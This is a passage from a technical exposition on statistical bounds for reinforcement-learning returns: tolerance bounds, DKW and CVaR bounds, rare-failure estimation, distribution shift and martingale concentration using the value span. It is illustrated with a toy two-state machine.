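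A tolerance bound limits this kind of bad luck. As defined by Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, a tolerance region contains at least a chosen share of the population, with at least a chosen probability over the data. For the smallest return, the requirement is $(1-p)^n \le \delta$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

With $p$ and $\delta$ both 5%, this gives 59 rollouts. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future returns will match or exceed the smallest of those 59.

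Samuel Wilks published this approach in 1941, and engineers in other fields still use it to choose sample sizes. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) lists the same 59 samples, as well as 299 for covering 99% of the population with 95% confidence and 459 for covering 99% with 99% confidence.

With more rollouts, the engineer can use a higher-ranked return as the bound. The $k$-th smallest return is a valid bound if a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability $p$ is below $k$ with probability at most $\delta$. The machine's true 5% point is about 422, and its average bounds are as follows.

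| Rollouts | Return used as the bound | Guarantee | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | smallest | 95% for the next return, averaged over the data | 413 |
| 59 | smallest | 95% of future returns, with 95% confidence | 391 |
| 93 | second smallest | same | 400 |
| 124 | third smallest | same | 404 |
| 1,000 | 39th smallest | same | 416 |

*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method as conservative because the rank must be a whole number. With 92 rollouts, for example, the engineer still has to use the smallest return, although the actual confidence is 99.1%. With 93, the engineer can use the second smallest.

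Another criticism is that the bound varies from sample to sample. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulates 1,000 samples of 59 runs and finds that the worst case is more extreme than in the previous sample about half the time. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but it can mislead. The smallest of 59 machine returns has a standard deviation of about 22, so a lower minimum in a second evaluation isn't evidence that the machine has got worse.

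Vovk (2012) shows in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that, if the rollouts are independent, a conformal bound is also a tolerance bound for a slightly smaller share of the population. With 1,000 rollouts, a 95% conformal bound covers at least 93.8% of future returns with 95% confidence. Vovk's simpler formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, gives 91.1%.

An operator with a fixed number of deployments ahead may prefer a guarantee about that batch. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution of the number of returns in the batch that satisfy the bound. If the operator runs the machine 100 more times and the bound is the smallest of 19 returns, there is a 13% chance that more than ten of the 100 fall below it. With 59 rollouts the chance is 0.5%. The next $m$ returns all stay above the smallest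 of $n$ when the lowest of the $n+m$ is among the first $n$, which has probability $n/(n+m)$. A 95% guarantee for the whole batch therefore requires 19 rollouts per deployment, or 1,900 for 100 deployments.

### The whole distribution at once

An engineer who doesn't yet know which threshold will matter can bound all of them together. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a return is at most $x$, and $\hat F_n(x)$ the share of the $n$ observed returns that are at most $x$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves:

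$$\Pr\left(\sup_x \left|\hat F_n(x) - F(x)\right| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} .$$

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 at every threshold, with $\delta = 0.05$, takes $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or 738 rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number for a single threshold chosen in advance, so by these bounds, covering every threshold takes no more rollouts than covering one. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, note that the leading factor of 2 in the bound can't be improved.

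The original inequality dates from 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990, with a mild restriction on the failure probability. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, removes the restriction from the one-sided version. The proof sweeps the threshold from high returns to low ones and tracks the quantity

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{(1+\lambda)^n}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{F(x)}\right)^{n\hat F_n(x)},$$

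for a fixed $\lambda > 0$. Given the number of returns below one threshold, the number below a lower threshold is binomial, and it follows that $M$ neither rises nor falls on average during the sweep. Its mean is always 1, much like the wealth of the gambler in a betting interval. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, and a value that high is what too large a gap between the curves would produce.

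An error of 0.05 is modest near the median, but at the 5% point it means the true probability could be anything from 0 to 10%. With 738 rollouts, the one-sided inequality gives the engineer only the fourth smallest return as a lower bound for 95% of future returns, while a binomial calculation for that bound alone gives roughly the 27th smallest.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend bounding the whole distribution for robot policies, because a policy with a high average return can still have a long tail of poor runs. They replace the one-sided inequality with an exact formula from 1951. At 95% confidence, this narrows the allowed gap only slightly, from 0.387 to 0.369 with ten rollouts and from 0.194 to 0.189 with forty. They computed 100 bounds for each of five simulated manipulation tasks, using 40 rollouts per bound,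 and 91% to 97% of the bounds held.

### The mean of the worst returns

A bound that covers 95% of returns doesn't show how bad the other 5% are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures this as the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of returns. For the machine, the worst 5% of returns average about 402, only 20 below the 5% point. For the policy that loses 10,000 once in a thousand rollouts, the 1% point is still 100, but the worst 1% of returns average −910.

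One way to bound CVaR uses the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The true distribution may have up to $\varepsilon$ more probability at low returns than the sample does, so the engineer moves probability $\varepsilon$ from the highest returns to the worst possible return and computes the CVaR of the altered sample. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives bounds of this type and shows that those of Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) are a special case.

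This lower bound on CVaR is loose for the machine, whose true CVaR is 402. With 738 rollouts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.045, so the calculation sets nine-tenths of the worst 5% of returns to 0 and the bound is about 36. Even with 15,000 rollouts, the bound is only about 318.

Some of this is unavoidable. If the machine failed to work at all in 0.24% of rollouts, the mean of its worst 5% would drop by 20, yet a sample of about 1,250 rollouts would still have a 5% chance of including none of those failures. A method that uses only the range of returns therefore can't reliably estimate that mean to within 20 from fewer rollouts. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) shows the general pattern. In its bound for values between 0 and 1, the number of rollouts $n$ appears only in the product $\alpha n$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged, so for the worst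 5%, a thousand rollouts count as fifty.

If returns have no known lower limit, bounding CVaR requires an assumption that bounding quantiles doesn't. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds quantiles without restricting the tail, but its bounds for CVaR assume that extreme values become rare quickly. CVaR averages the worst returns, so without this assumption a single unseen outcome could be bad enough to change it by any amount.

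### Failures that have not happened yet

When a rollout simply succeeds or fails, the counts from Wilks's method turn into limits on the failure rate. If $n$ independent rollouts produce no failure, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the 95% upper limit

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean rollouts leave room for a failure rate of nearly 10%, and ruling out 1% takes 299. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed to surgeons, recommends the rule as a corrective to the habit of treating a technique as safe because no patient has yet come to harm.

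A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes this test by completing 299 rollouts without a failure only 22% of the time. An engineer who wants to allow one failure has to plan 473 rollouts from the start, because running 299 and extending to 473 only if one fails would raise the chance of wrongly approving a policy with a 1% failure rate to 7.6%.

The engineer needs 2,995,731 rollouts without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. At a minute each, they would take one machine 5.7 years, running continuously. Estimating such a rate takes even longer. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 failures, which take about 100 million rollouts to observe.

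### Making rare failures common

When failures are rare, the engineer can make them more frequent in a simulator and then correct the estimate for the change. For example, the probability that the machine never works in a 125-step rollout is $0.5 \times 0.9^{124}$, about 1.06 in a million. Plain simulation would need about 94 million rollouts to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

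Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator and weights each rollout by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. Suppose the engineer lowers the repair probability from 0.1 to 0.01. The machine then stays broken throughout in 14% of rollouts. Each of these gets a weight of $(0.9/0.99)^{124}$, or 7.4 in a million, and the other rollouts count as zero. The average is still correct in expectation, and about 600 rollouts give a standard error of 10% of the true value.

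Importance sampling worked so well here because the failure can happen in only one way, which the engineer knew. Suppose a sensor fault could also cause the failure, with another one-in-a-million chance, and the altered simulator left that fault as rare as before. The 600 rollouts would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would look precise but be about half the true rate. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a badly designed importance sampler can do much worse than plain simulation.

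Researchers have therefore tried to learn the altered probabilities. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a sampler whose probabilities depend on the current state, and combines several samplers to cover different ways of failing. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the environment as an adversary with its own policy, and uses importance weights to correct for the failures this adversary causes.

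Splitting breaks the rare event into stages without changing the probabilities. The machine first has to stay broken for 15 steps, with probability 11%, and then for five more periods of 22 steps, with probability just under 10% each. The simulator starts many runs, discards those in which the machine recovers, and restarts copies of the rest to fill the next stage. Multiplying the fractions of runs that get through each of the six stages gives the estimate. About 5,400 short runs per stage, 32,000 in all, bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to automated driving, with stages defined by how close a simulated car has come to breaking a traffic rule.

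Splitting needs a measure of progress towards failure. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good one highly non-trivial. Splitting gains nothing when failure happens in one sudden step.

Both methods also estimate the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from that of the real system. If the machine's true repair probability were 0.09 instead of 0.1, it would stay broken for all 125 steps almost four times as often. The methods save millions of rollouts, but the engineer needs to know the environment's probabilities very accurately, which also takes real data.

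### The average over many deployments

An operator of many machines may care about the average of the next $m$ returns. With $n$ independent test rollouts, the average of those rollouts predicts it with an error whose standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}} .$$

With $n = 100$, this is 15.7 for ten deployments, 6.7 for a hundred and 4.8 for ten thousand. With ten thousand deployments, almost all of the error comes from the test, so more rollouts help, unlike with a single deployment.

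The rank argument also works for averages if the engineer groups the test rollouts. For 100 deployments, the engineer splits 1,900 rollouts into 19 groups of 100. The smallest group average is a 95% lower bound on the average return of the next 100 deployments, and for the machine it is typically about 491. The smallest of the 1,900 individual returns is a 95% lower bound on all of the next 100 returns simultaneously, but it is only about 340.

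Averaging reduces only the randomness that the deployments don't share. If a tenth of the variance comes from something common to all machines, such as the quality of a batch of spare parts, the standard deviation of their average return can't fall below 15, however many machines there are.

### When the next rollout is different

These counts assume that future rollouts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose wear raises the machine's breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.12 and repairs don't change. The expected return falls to about 455, and 24% of returns are below 422, the old 5% point. More rollouts before the change would only have given a more accurate estimate of the old 5% point.

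If the change is small, coverage can drop only slightly. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) uses the fact that coverage drops by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. For the worn machine this distance is about 0.38, so a bound with 95% coverage would keep at least 57%, and it actually keeps 76%. But an engineer can rarely know the distance without rollouts from the new environment, and those could be used to compute a new bound directly.

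It's also hard to guess which changes matter. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, changing the handled object's colour badly hurt the policies for two tasks but did little harm in two others. Their real robot, trained to pour ice from a red cup, succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts with unfamiliar objects on the table, but in only 4 of 50 when one of those objects was also red. Conditions can even change during a test, and Vincent and colleagues give a sunset between rollouts as an example that breaks the assumption.

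A change in start states alone can cause the same problem. If the engineer always tests the machine from a working start for five steps, every return is at least 1, however many rollouts there are. From a broken start, 66% of rollouts return 0. If the test includes both kinds of start but in the wrong proportions, the engineer can correct a conformal bound by weighting the rollouts to match the right proportions, if those are known. This doesn't work for a start state that the test left out, because there are no rollouts from it to weight.

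## Why does a single return stay near its expected value?

The bounds so far treat a return as a single number and ignore the steps that produced it. They are almost useless for one return of the machine over 1,000 steps. With $n = 1$, Hoeffding's inequality gives ±1,358, although no return can be more than 500 from the mean. An engineer who knows how much more a working state is worth than a broken one can get ±215 before running any rollouts. This tighter bound requires a version of the inequality for dependent quantities, because the steps depend on each other.

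### A running forecast

During a rollout, the engineer can forecast the final return by adding the reward collected so far to the reward still expected. Let $V_t(s)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ to the end of the rollout when the state at step $t$ is $s$. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so $V_T = 0$. The forecast just before step $t$ is

$$F_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i + V_t(S_t) .$$

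It starts at $V_0(S_0)$, the expected return from the start state, and ends at the return $G_T$ itself. Adding up its changes from step to step makes all the intermediate forecasts cancel, which leaves

$$G_T - V_0(S_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\, r_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) - V_t(S_t) \,\right] .$$

Suppose the machine runs for three steps and is working, working and then broken. From a working start, the expected return is 2.72.

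| Step | State | Reward | Forecast before | Forecast after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | working | 1 | 2.72 | 2.90 | +0.18 |
| 1 | working | 1 | 2.90 | 2.00 | −0.90 |
| 2 | broken | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The changes add up to −0.72, which is the return of 2 minus the expected 2.72. The last change is zero because the reward depends only on the state, which the engineer knows by then.

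By definition, $V_t(s)$ is the mean of $r_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1})$ when the state at step $t$ is $s$. The change in the forecast, $r_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) - V_t(S_t)$, therefore has an expected value of zero, given everything that has happened before. A random increment with this property is a martingale difference, and the running total of such increments is a martingale. In reinforcement learning, this change is also called the temporal-difference error. Many learning algorithms compute it with an estimated value function and use it to correct the estimate.

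Martingale differences don't have to be independent or identically distributed. With many steps left, a working machine is worth 5 more than a broken one, because its chance of working $t$ steps later is higher by $0.8^t$, and these terms sum to 5. When a working machine keeps working, the forecast rises by 0.5, and when it breaks, the forecast falls by 4.5. When a broken machine stays broken, the forecast falls by 0.5, and when it starts working again, the forecast rises by 4.5. The possible changes depend on the current state, but they average to zero in either state.

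This construction doesn't depend on the Markov property. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (Raginsky and Sason, 2012) shows that the successive expectations of any quantity with a finite mean form a martingale as information about it arrives. The Markov property makes the forecast depend on the past only through the reward collected and the present state, so a few numbers about $V$ are enough to bound how much the forecast can change at each step.

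Sayedana and colleagues prove their results for deterministic policies and for rewards fixed by the state and action. The current state then determines the reward, so each change in the forecast is the value of the next state minus its expectation. The identity above also holds when the policy randomises its actions or the rewards are noisy, provided that $V$ averages over this randomness, but the changes in the forecast can be larger. If each working step gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability instead of always 1, the expected return would stay the same, but the possible changes after a working step would span 7 units instead of 5.

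### Azuma–Hoeffding

If the surprises can't be large, they are unlikely to add up to much, because positive and negative ones tend to cancel. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality makes this precise. Suppose that $D_0, \dots, D_{T-1}$ are martingale differences and that $|D_t|$ never exceeds a constant $c_t$. Then

$$\Pr\left( \left| \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_t \right| \ge \varepsilon \right) \le 2 \exp\left( - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2 \sum_t c_t^2} \right) .$$

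Hoeffding already discussed dependent sums in 1963, and Azuma extended the result to martingales in 1967. The proof follows that of Hoeffding's inequality, except that the mean of $e^{\lambda \sum D_t}$ no longer splits into a product of separate means. Raginsky and Sason instead remove the terms one at a time, starting with the last:

1. Fix everything that happened before the last step. The earlier terms are then known numbers, and only $D_{T-1}$ is still random.
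2. Given that past, $D_{T-1}$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length $2c_{T-1}$. Hoeffding's bound on the exponential therefore limits the mean of $e^{\lambda D_{T-1}}$ to $e^{\lambda^2 c_{T-1}^2/2}$.
3. This limit is the same for every past, so it comes out of the expectation as a constant factor. Repeat with the step before.

After $T$ rounds, the mean of the whole exponential is at most $e^{\lambda^2 \sum c_t^2/2}$. The rest of the proof is the same as Hoeffding's, with $\lambda = \varepsilon/\sum c_t^2$.

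To apply this to returns, Sayedana and colleagues define $K$ as the most by which the value of the next state can differ from its expectation one step earlier. Setting every $c_t$ to $K$ and solving for the error gives, for a complete rollout, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left| G_T - V_0(S_0) \right| \le K \sqrt{2T \ln(2/\delta)} .$$

In the finite-horizon theorem, $K$ may differ from step to step, and the sum of its squares replaces $K^2 T$. This makes little difference for the machine, because its $K$ falls below 4.5 only in the last few steps. With $K = 4.5$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is ±387 around the expected return from the actual start state, which is 502.5 or 497.5. If a fair coin decides the start state, the toss adds a surprise of size 2.5. The final step has no surprise, so the toss can take its place in the sum, and ±387 also holds around 500.

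The same formula applies to an episode that ends at a random time if it is certain to end within $T$ steps, because every surprise after the end is zero.

When a rollout stops early, the forecast still contains an end term, $V_T(S_T)$, for the reward not yet collected. Sayedana and colleagues state a simpler bound for this case, which compares the reward so far with the expected return of the full episode and allows only the span $H$, the largest value of $V$ minus the smallest, for the end term. That allowance is too small. If the machine stops after 100 of its 1,000 steps, the simpler bound puts the reward so far within about 127 of the full expected return, but that reward is at most 100, which is always at least about 400 below the expected return. A partial rollout should be compared with the expected reward over the same number of steps, which makes it a complete rollout with a shorter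 horizon and removes the end term.

Sayedana and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their bounds are the first non-asymptotic ones for cumulative reward in these settings. The supplement to *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward* derives older, related Hoeffding bounds for Markov chains and decision processes, following work that Tracol published in 2009.

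### Half the span is enough

The bound with $K$ allows for a surprise of up to 4.5 in either direction at every step, but in any given state a surprise that large is possible in only one direction. The surprise is +0.5 or −4.5 when the machine is working, and −0.5 or +4.5 when it's broken. In each state the two values are 5 apart, which is the span.

Hoeffding's bound on the exponential depends only on the length of the interval that contains the surprise. Given the past, the interval has length at most $H$, so step 2 of the proof gives $e^{\lambda^2 H^2/8}$ instead of $e^{\lambda^2 K^2/2}$. In the final bound, $H/2$ therefore replaces $K$:

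$$\left| G_T - V_0(S_0) \right| \le \frac{H}{2} \sqrt{2T \ln(2/\delta)} .$$

For the machine this is ±215. The improvement requires no further information, because anyone who can compute $K$ can also compute $H$.

The interval's position has to be free to change with the state. Raginsky and Sason also give a version of the inequality for increments between two fixed numbers, and *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (2015) quotes a 1989 theorem of McDiarmid's that also fixes the interval's position in advance. Neither version would help here, because the machine's surprises across both states run from −4.5 to 4.5, and half the length of that interval is $K$ again. The interval can move because the proof fixes the past before using it, so only its length has to be constant. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes a similar gain for functions of independent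 variables, where using the true range of the increments improves the exponent by a factor of 4. For the machine, the factor is $(4.5/2.5)^2 = 3.24$.

The constant $H/2$ is never larger than $K$ as Sayedana and colleagues define it. Their maximum runs over all states, including those the chain can't reach in one step. The expected value of $V$ at the next state lies between the smallest and largest values of $V$, so it is at least $H/2$ away from one of them.

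If the chain can reach only a few states from each one, the bound can use a smaller number than the span. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of 50 cells, at most one cell per step, and each cell is worth 1 more than the one before. The span is 49, but the values of the cells it can reach in one step differ by at most 2. Each surprise therefore lies in an interval of length 2, and the bound is almost 25 times narrower than one based on the span. The same reasoning applies to the noisy machine, whose surprises have a range of up to 7. Using half that range in the bound gives about ±300.

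The span measures how long good or bad luck lasts. If the machine's state were an independent coin toss at every step, $H$ would be 1 and the bound ±43. The real machine's bound is five times wider because being in the working state now adds five units of reward in total. If the switching probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1, $H$ would be close to 50 and the bound about ±2,147, which is useless because the return always lies between 0 and 1,000.

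The bound is tighter relative to the range of possible returns in longer rollouts, because the bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$ while the range grows with $T$. For the original machine, the $H$ bound becomes narrower than that range at 185 steps, and the $K$ bound at about 600. Over 100,000 steps, the $H$ bound is ±2,147 around an expected return of 50,000, or about 4% of the expected return.

The same argument limits the number of rollouts needed for an average. The surprises of $n$ independent rollouts form one long martingale with $nT$ terms, so the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expected return with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

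$$n \ge \frac{H^2 T \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

This is Hoeffding's count with the squared range of the return, $R^2$, replaced by $H^2 T$. For a fixed tolerance, the number of rollouts grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$. For the machine, $R^2$ is a million and $H^2 T$ is 25,000, so a tolerance of 20 requires 116 rollouts instead of 4,612. Gaffke's interval and Bernstein's inequality require a similar number, but Gaffke's interval uses the data and Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, while this count uses the span.

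### Discounting and truncation

Discounting shrinks the later surprises. Let $V(s)$ now be the expected discounted return from state $s$, which no longer depends on the step. It satisfies $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1})]$, where the expectation is for a step that begins in state $s$. Multiplying each step's surprise by $\gamma^t$ and adding them up gives

$$G^{\gamma}_T - V(S_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\, r_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t) \,\right] - \gamma^T V(S_T) ,$$

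where $G^{\gamma}_T$ is the discounted reward of the first $T$ steps. When rewards are fixed by the state and action, the term for step $t$ is at most $\gamma^{t+1} K$. The squares of these limits form a geometric series, and the end term lies between 0 and $\gamma^T R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$\left| G^{\gamma}_T - V(S_0) \right| \le K \sqrt{ 2\, \frac{\gamma^2 - \gamma^{2T+2}}{1-\gamma^2}\, \ln\frac{2}{\delta} } + \frac{\gamma^T R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} .$$

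This is Sayedana and colleagues' discounted bound, and $H/2$ can again replace $K$. The fraction under the root plays the role of the number of steps, and it approaches $T$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1 with $T$ fixed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it never exceeds 49.3, however long the rollout, so random variation averages out no better in a discounted return than in an undiscounted return over about 49 steps.

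That is too few for this machine. Its discounted span is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.8) = 4.81$, and $K$ is nine-tenths of that, or 4.33. For a very long rollout, the bound with $K$ is ±82. A rollout from a working start has an expected return of 52.4 and collects at least 1 on the first step. Since the discounted return lies between 0 and 100, it can't deviate from 52.4 by more than about 51, so the bound with $K$ excludes nothing. The bound with $H/2$ is ±46, which excludes only a few extreme returns. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the possible deviations are ten times larger, and the two bounds, ±272 and ±151, both exclude some of them.

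| Method | One return, 1,000 steps | One discounted return, γ = 0.99 | Rollouts for an average within 20, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, range of the return | ±1,358 | ±136 | 4,612 |
| Azuma–Hoeffding with $K$ | ±387 | ±82 | 374 |
| Azuma–Hoeffding with $H/2$ | ±215 | ±46 | 116 |
| Normal approximation | ±93 | ±20 | 22 |

The truncation term tells the engineer how long to run. To keep the omitted reward below $\tau$, a rollout needs

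$$T \ge \frac{\ln\left( R_{\max} / ((1-\gamma)\tau) \right)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of at most 1 takes about 458 steps, and each further factor of ten takes another 229. At $\gamma = 0.999$ an error of 1 takes about 6,900 steps, because the effective horizon is ten times longer and the possible return is larger as well.

Truncation never makes a return larger, so the error always has the same sign. Adding half of the largest possible omission to every return therefore halves the largest possible error, though the error can then be in either direction. This reduces the 458 steps to about 390.

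Running more rollouts doesn't reduce the error from cutting each one short, so that error takes up a fixed part of the tolerance. Suppose the engineer wants the average discounted return within 2 of the expected value from a fixed start state. Rollouts of 459 steps can omit up to 1 of the return, which leaves 1 for random error, and the $H$ bound then requires about 2,100 rollouts. Rollouts of 688 steps omit at most 0.1, so about 580 are enough. In total, the longer rollouts take around 400,000 steps and the shorter ones over 960,000.

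### Why the bound is still too wide

Even with $H/2$, the bound for one undiscounted return is more than twice as wide as the range that contains 95% of returns. Two examples by Raginsky and Sason show why the bound is loose. If every increment is $+d$ or $-d$ with equal probability, the exponent in the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is exact. In their other example, an increment is rarely $+d$ and usually a small negative step. The inequality still allows for steps of $d$ in either direction, so it misses most of the improvement that the smaller variance allows.

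The broken machine fits the second example exactly. Its surprise is +4.5 with probability 0.1 and −0.5 otherwise, so its variance is 2.25, while the bound with $K$ uses $4.5^2 = 20.25$. This makes the exponent too small by a factor of nine. Replacing $K$ with $H/2$ gives $(H/2)^2 = 6.25$ and reduces the factor to 2.8. Freedman's inequality uses the one-step variances directly and can remove most of the remaining gap.

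### Do you need to know V already?

Sayedana and colleagues note that computing $K$ or $H$ exactly requires solving the equation that defines the value function $V$. This looks circular because, for a finite horizon, $V_0$ is the expected return, so an engineer who can solve the equation doesn't need any rollouts to find it.

The bound still adds information, because the expected return alone doesn't show how far one return can differ from it. But an engineer with a complete model of a small system can compute the exact distribution of the return, which is more informative than any bound. For the machine, a computer can do this in about a million updates by tracking the probability of every combination of state and number of working steps so far. The bound is more useful to an engineer who knows something about the system's structure but not its full transition probabilities. An upper limit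 on the span is then enough, because the bound still holds if $H$ is replaced by any larger number.

A known reset provides such a limit. Suppose that at every step, whatever the state, there is a chance of at least $p$ that the next state comes from one fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the present state. Imagine two copies of the system that start in different states and reset at the same moments. After the first reset, both copies have the same expected future reward. Before it, their rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}$ per step. The expected wait for a reset is at most $1/p$ steps, so

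$$H \le \frac{R_{\max}}{p} .$$

The machine has a hidden reset of this kind, because switching with probability 0.1 has the same effect as choosing the next state by a fair coin toss with probability 0.2 and otherwise keeping the current state. With $p = 0.2$ the limit is 5, which equals the true span. Probability theorists call the existence of such a reset the Doeblin condition. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes this condition for every policy and uses it to define a "minorization time", which also covers resets that take several steps to become possible. *Policy Zooming* (2024) limits the span in a related way, by assuming a rate at which the effect of the chain's starting state fades.

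In the long-run average setting, the time to reach a particular state can serve the same purpose. Sayedana and colleagues prove that two states can't differ in value by more than $R_{\max}$ times the expected number of steps the policy takes to get from the better one to the other. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (2024) also uses the time to reach one fixed state to bound the value function for all policies at once. A broken machine takes ten steps on average to start working again, so the span is at most 10. That is twice the true span and would double the width of the bound.

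At $\delta = 0.05$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is narrower than the range of possible returns only if the limit on $H$ is below $\sqrt{T/7.4}$, which is about 12 for a rollout of 1,000 steps and 116 for 100,000 steps. Many real systems take more steps than that to recover from a bad state.

Sometimes the engineer can get a tighter bound from the same knowledge without using $V$. Suppose an operator restarts a system every 20 steps, always in the same way, and the engineer knows only this and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limits the span to 20, which gives a useless bound of ±859 for 1,000 steps. But the rollout consists of 50 independent blocks, each with a total reward between 0 and 20. Hoeffding's inequality applied to their sum gives ±192.

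*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses an inequality by Paulin that achieves something similar without scheduled restarts. It requires the most that changing a single state can alter the total, which is 1 for the machine, and a constant based on the mixing time, which is about 28. These give a bound of ±227, almost as good as the ±215 from the true span. For a machine that switches with probability 0.01, Paulin's inequality gives about ±2,400 over 10,000 steps, which is clearly better than the vacuous ±6,800 from the span. So the engineer can avoid the circularity, but only by knowing how fast the system recovers or mixes, which also has to be determined somehow.

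The diameter of an environment is the longest expected trip between two states when the agent uses the fastest policy for that trip. For optimal policies, the span is at most $R_{\max}$ times the diameter. This is a standard result, which *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) cites together with a lemma that the discounted span is at most twice the long-run one. Sayedana and colleagues state the same bound for every policy they consider in an environment where each state is reachable from every other, but it can fail for policies that are not optimal, because they may take much longer to move between states than the fastest policy. Suppose the machine has a button that changes its state at once, and the maintenance policy never presses it. The diameter is then 1, but the policy's span is still 5, and it would be 50 if the switching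 probability were 0.01.

Estimating the span from data is also difficult. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no number of samples is always enough to find a tight upper limit on the span of the optimal policy, even with a simulator that can start in any state. The hard cases have only three states, two actions and a true span of ½, but a tiny change in one reward would make a different policy optimal, and that policy could have a very large span. Several newer methods can learn good average-reward policies without being given the span or a similar quantity in advance, as earlier methods required, according to *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025). But learning a good policy this way doesn't provide the value of $H$ needed to calculate this bound.

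A fixed policy has no such ties between policies, but rare states cause a similar problem. Suppose the machine has a one-in-a-million chance per step of jamming, and a jam stops it for 10,000 steps on average. Only about one rollout in a thousand contains a jam, so a hundred rollouts will contain none about 90% of the time. Early in a rollout, the expected return from a jammed machine is nearly 480 lower than from a working one. This raises the span from 5 to almost 480 and the bound from ±215 to more than ±20,000, although the variance of the return rises by only about 4%.

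## How much does the variance of the return matter?

A rare event such as a jam can widen the span bound a hundredfold but barely change the variance of the return, because the variance weights each deviation from the mean by its probability. A bound based on the variance can therefore be much narrower.

### From single steps to the whole return

The discounted return minus its expected value is the sum of the surprises at each step, with the surprise at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If the state and action determine the reward, the surprise at step $t$, before that multiplication, is $\gamma$ times $V(S_{t+1})$ minus its expectation given $S_t$, or $\gamma\left(V(S_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t]\right)$. Given $S_t$, this surprise has variance $\gamma^2\sigma^2(S_t)$, where the one-step variance $\sigma^2(s)$ is the variance of the next state's value when the current state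 is $s$.

Squaring the sum gives the squares of the surprises and the products of every pair. In each product, the later surprise has mean zero given everything before it, including the earlier surprise, so the product averages to zero. Only the squares remain:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G^{\gamma} \mid S_0 = s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{2(t+1)}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2(S_t) \mid S_0 = s\right].$$

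This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the machine's two states differ in value by 4.81, and each has a 0.1 chance of switching, so $\sigma^2 = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 4.81^2 = 2.08$. Multiplying this by the sum of the weights, 49.3, gives a return variance of about 102.5. The standard deviation is therefore 10.1, and the 95% spread is about ±20.

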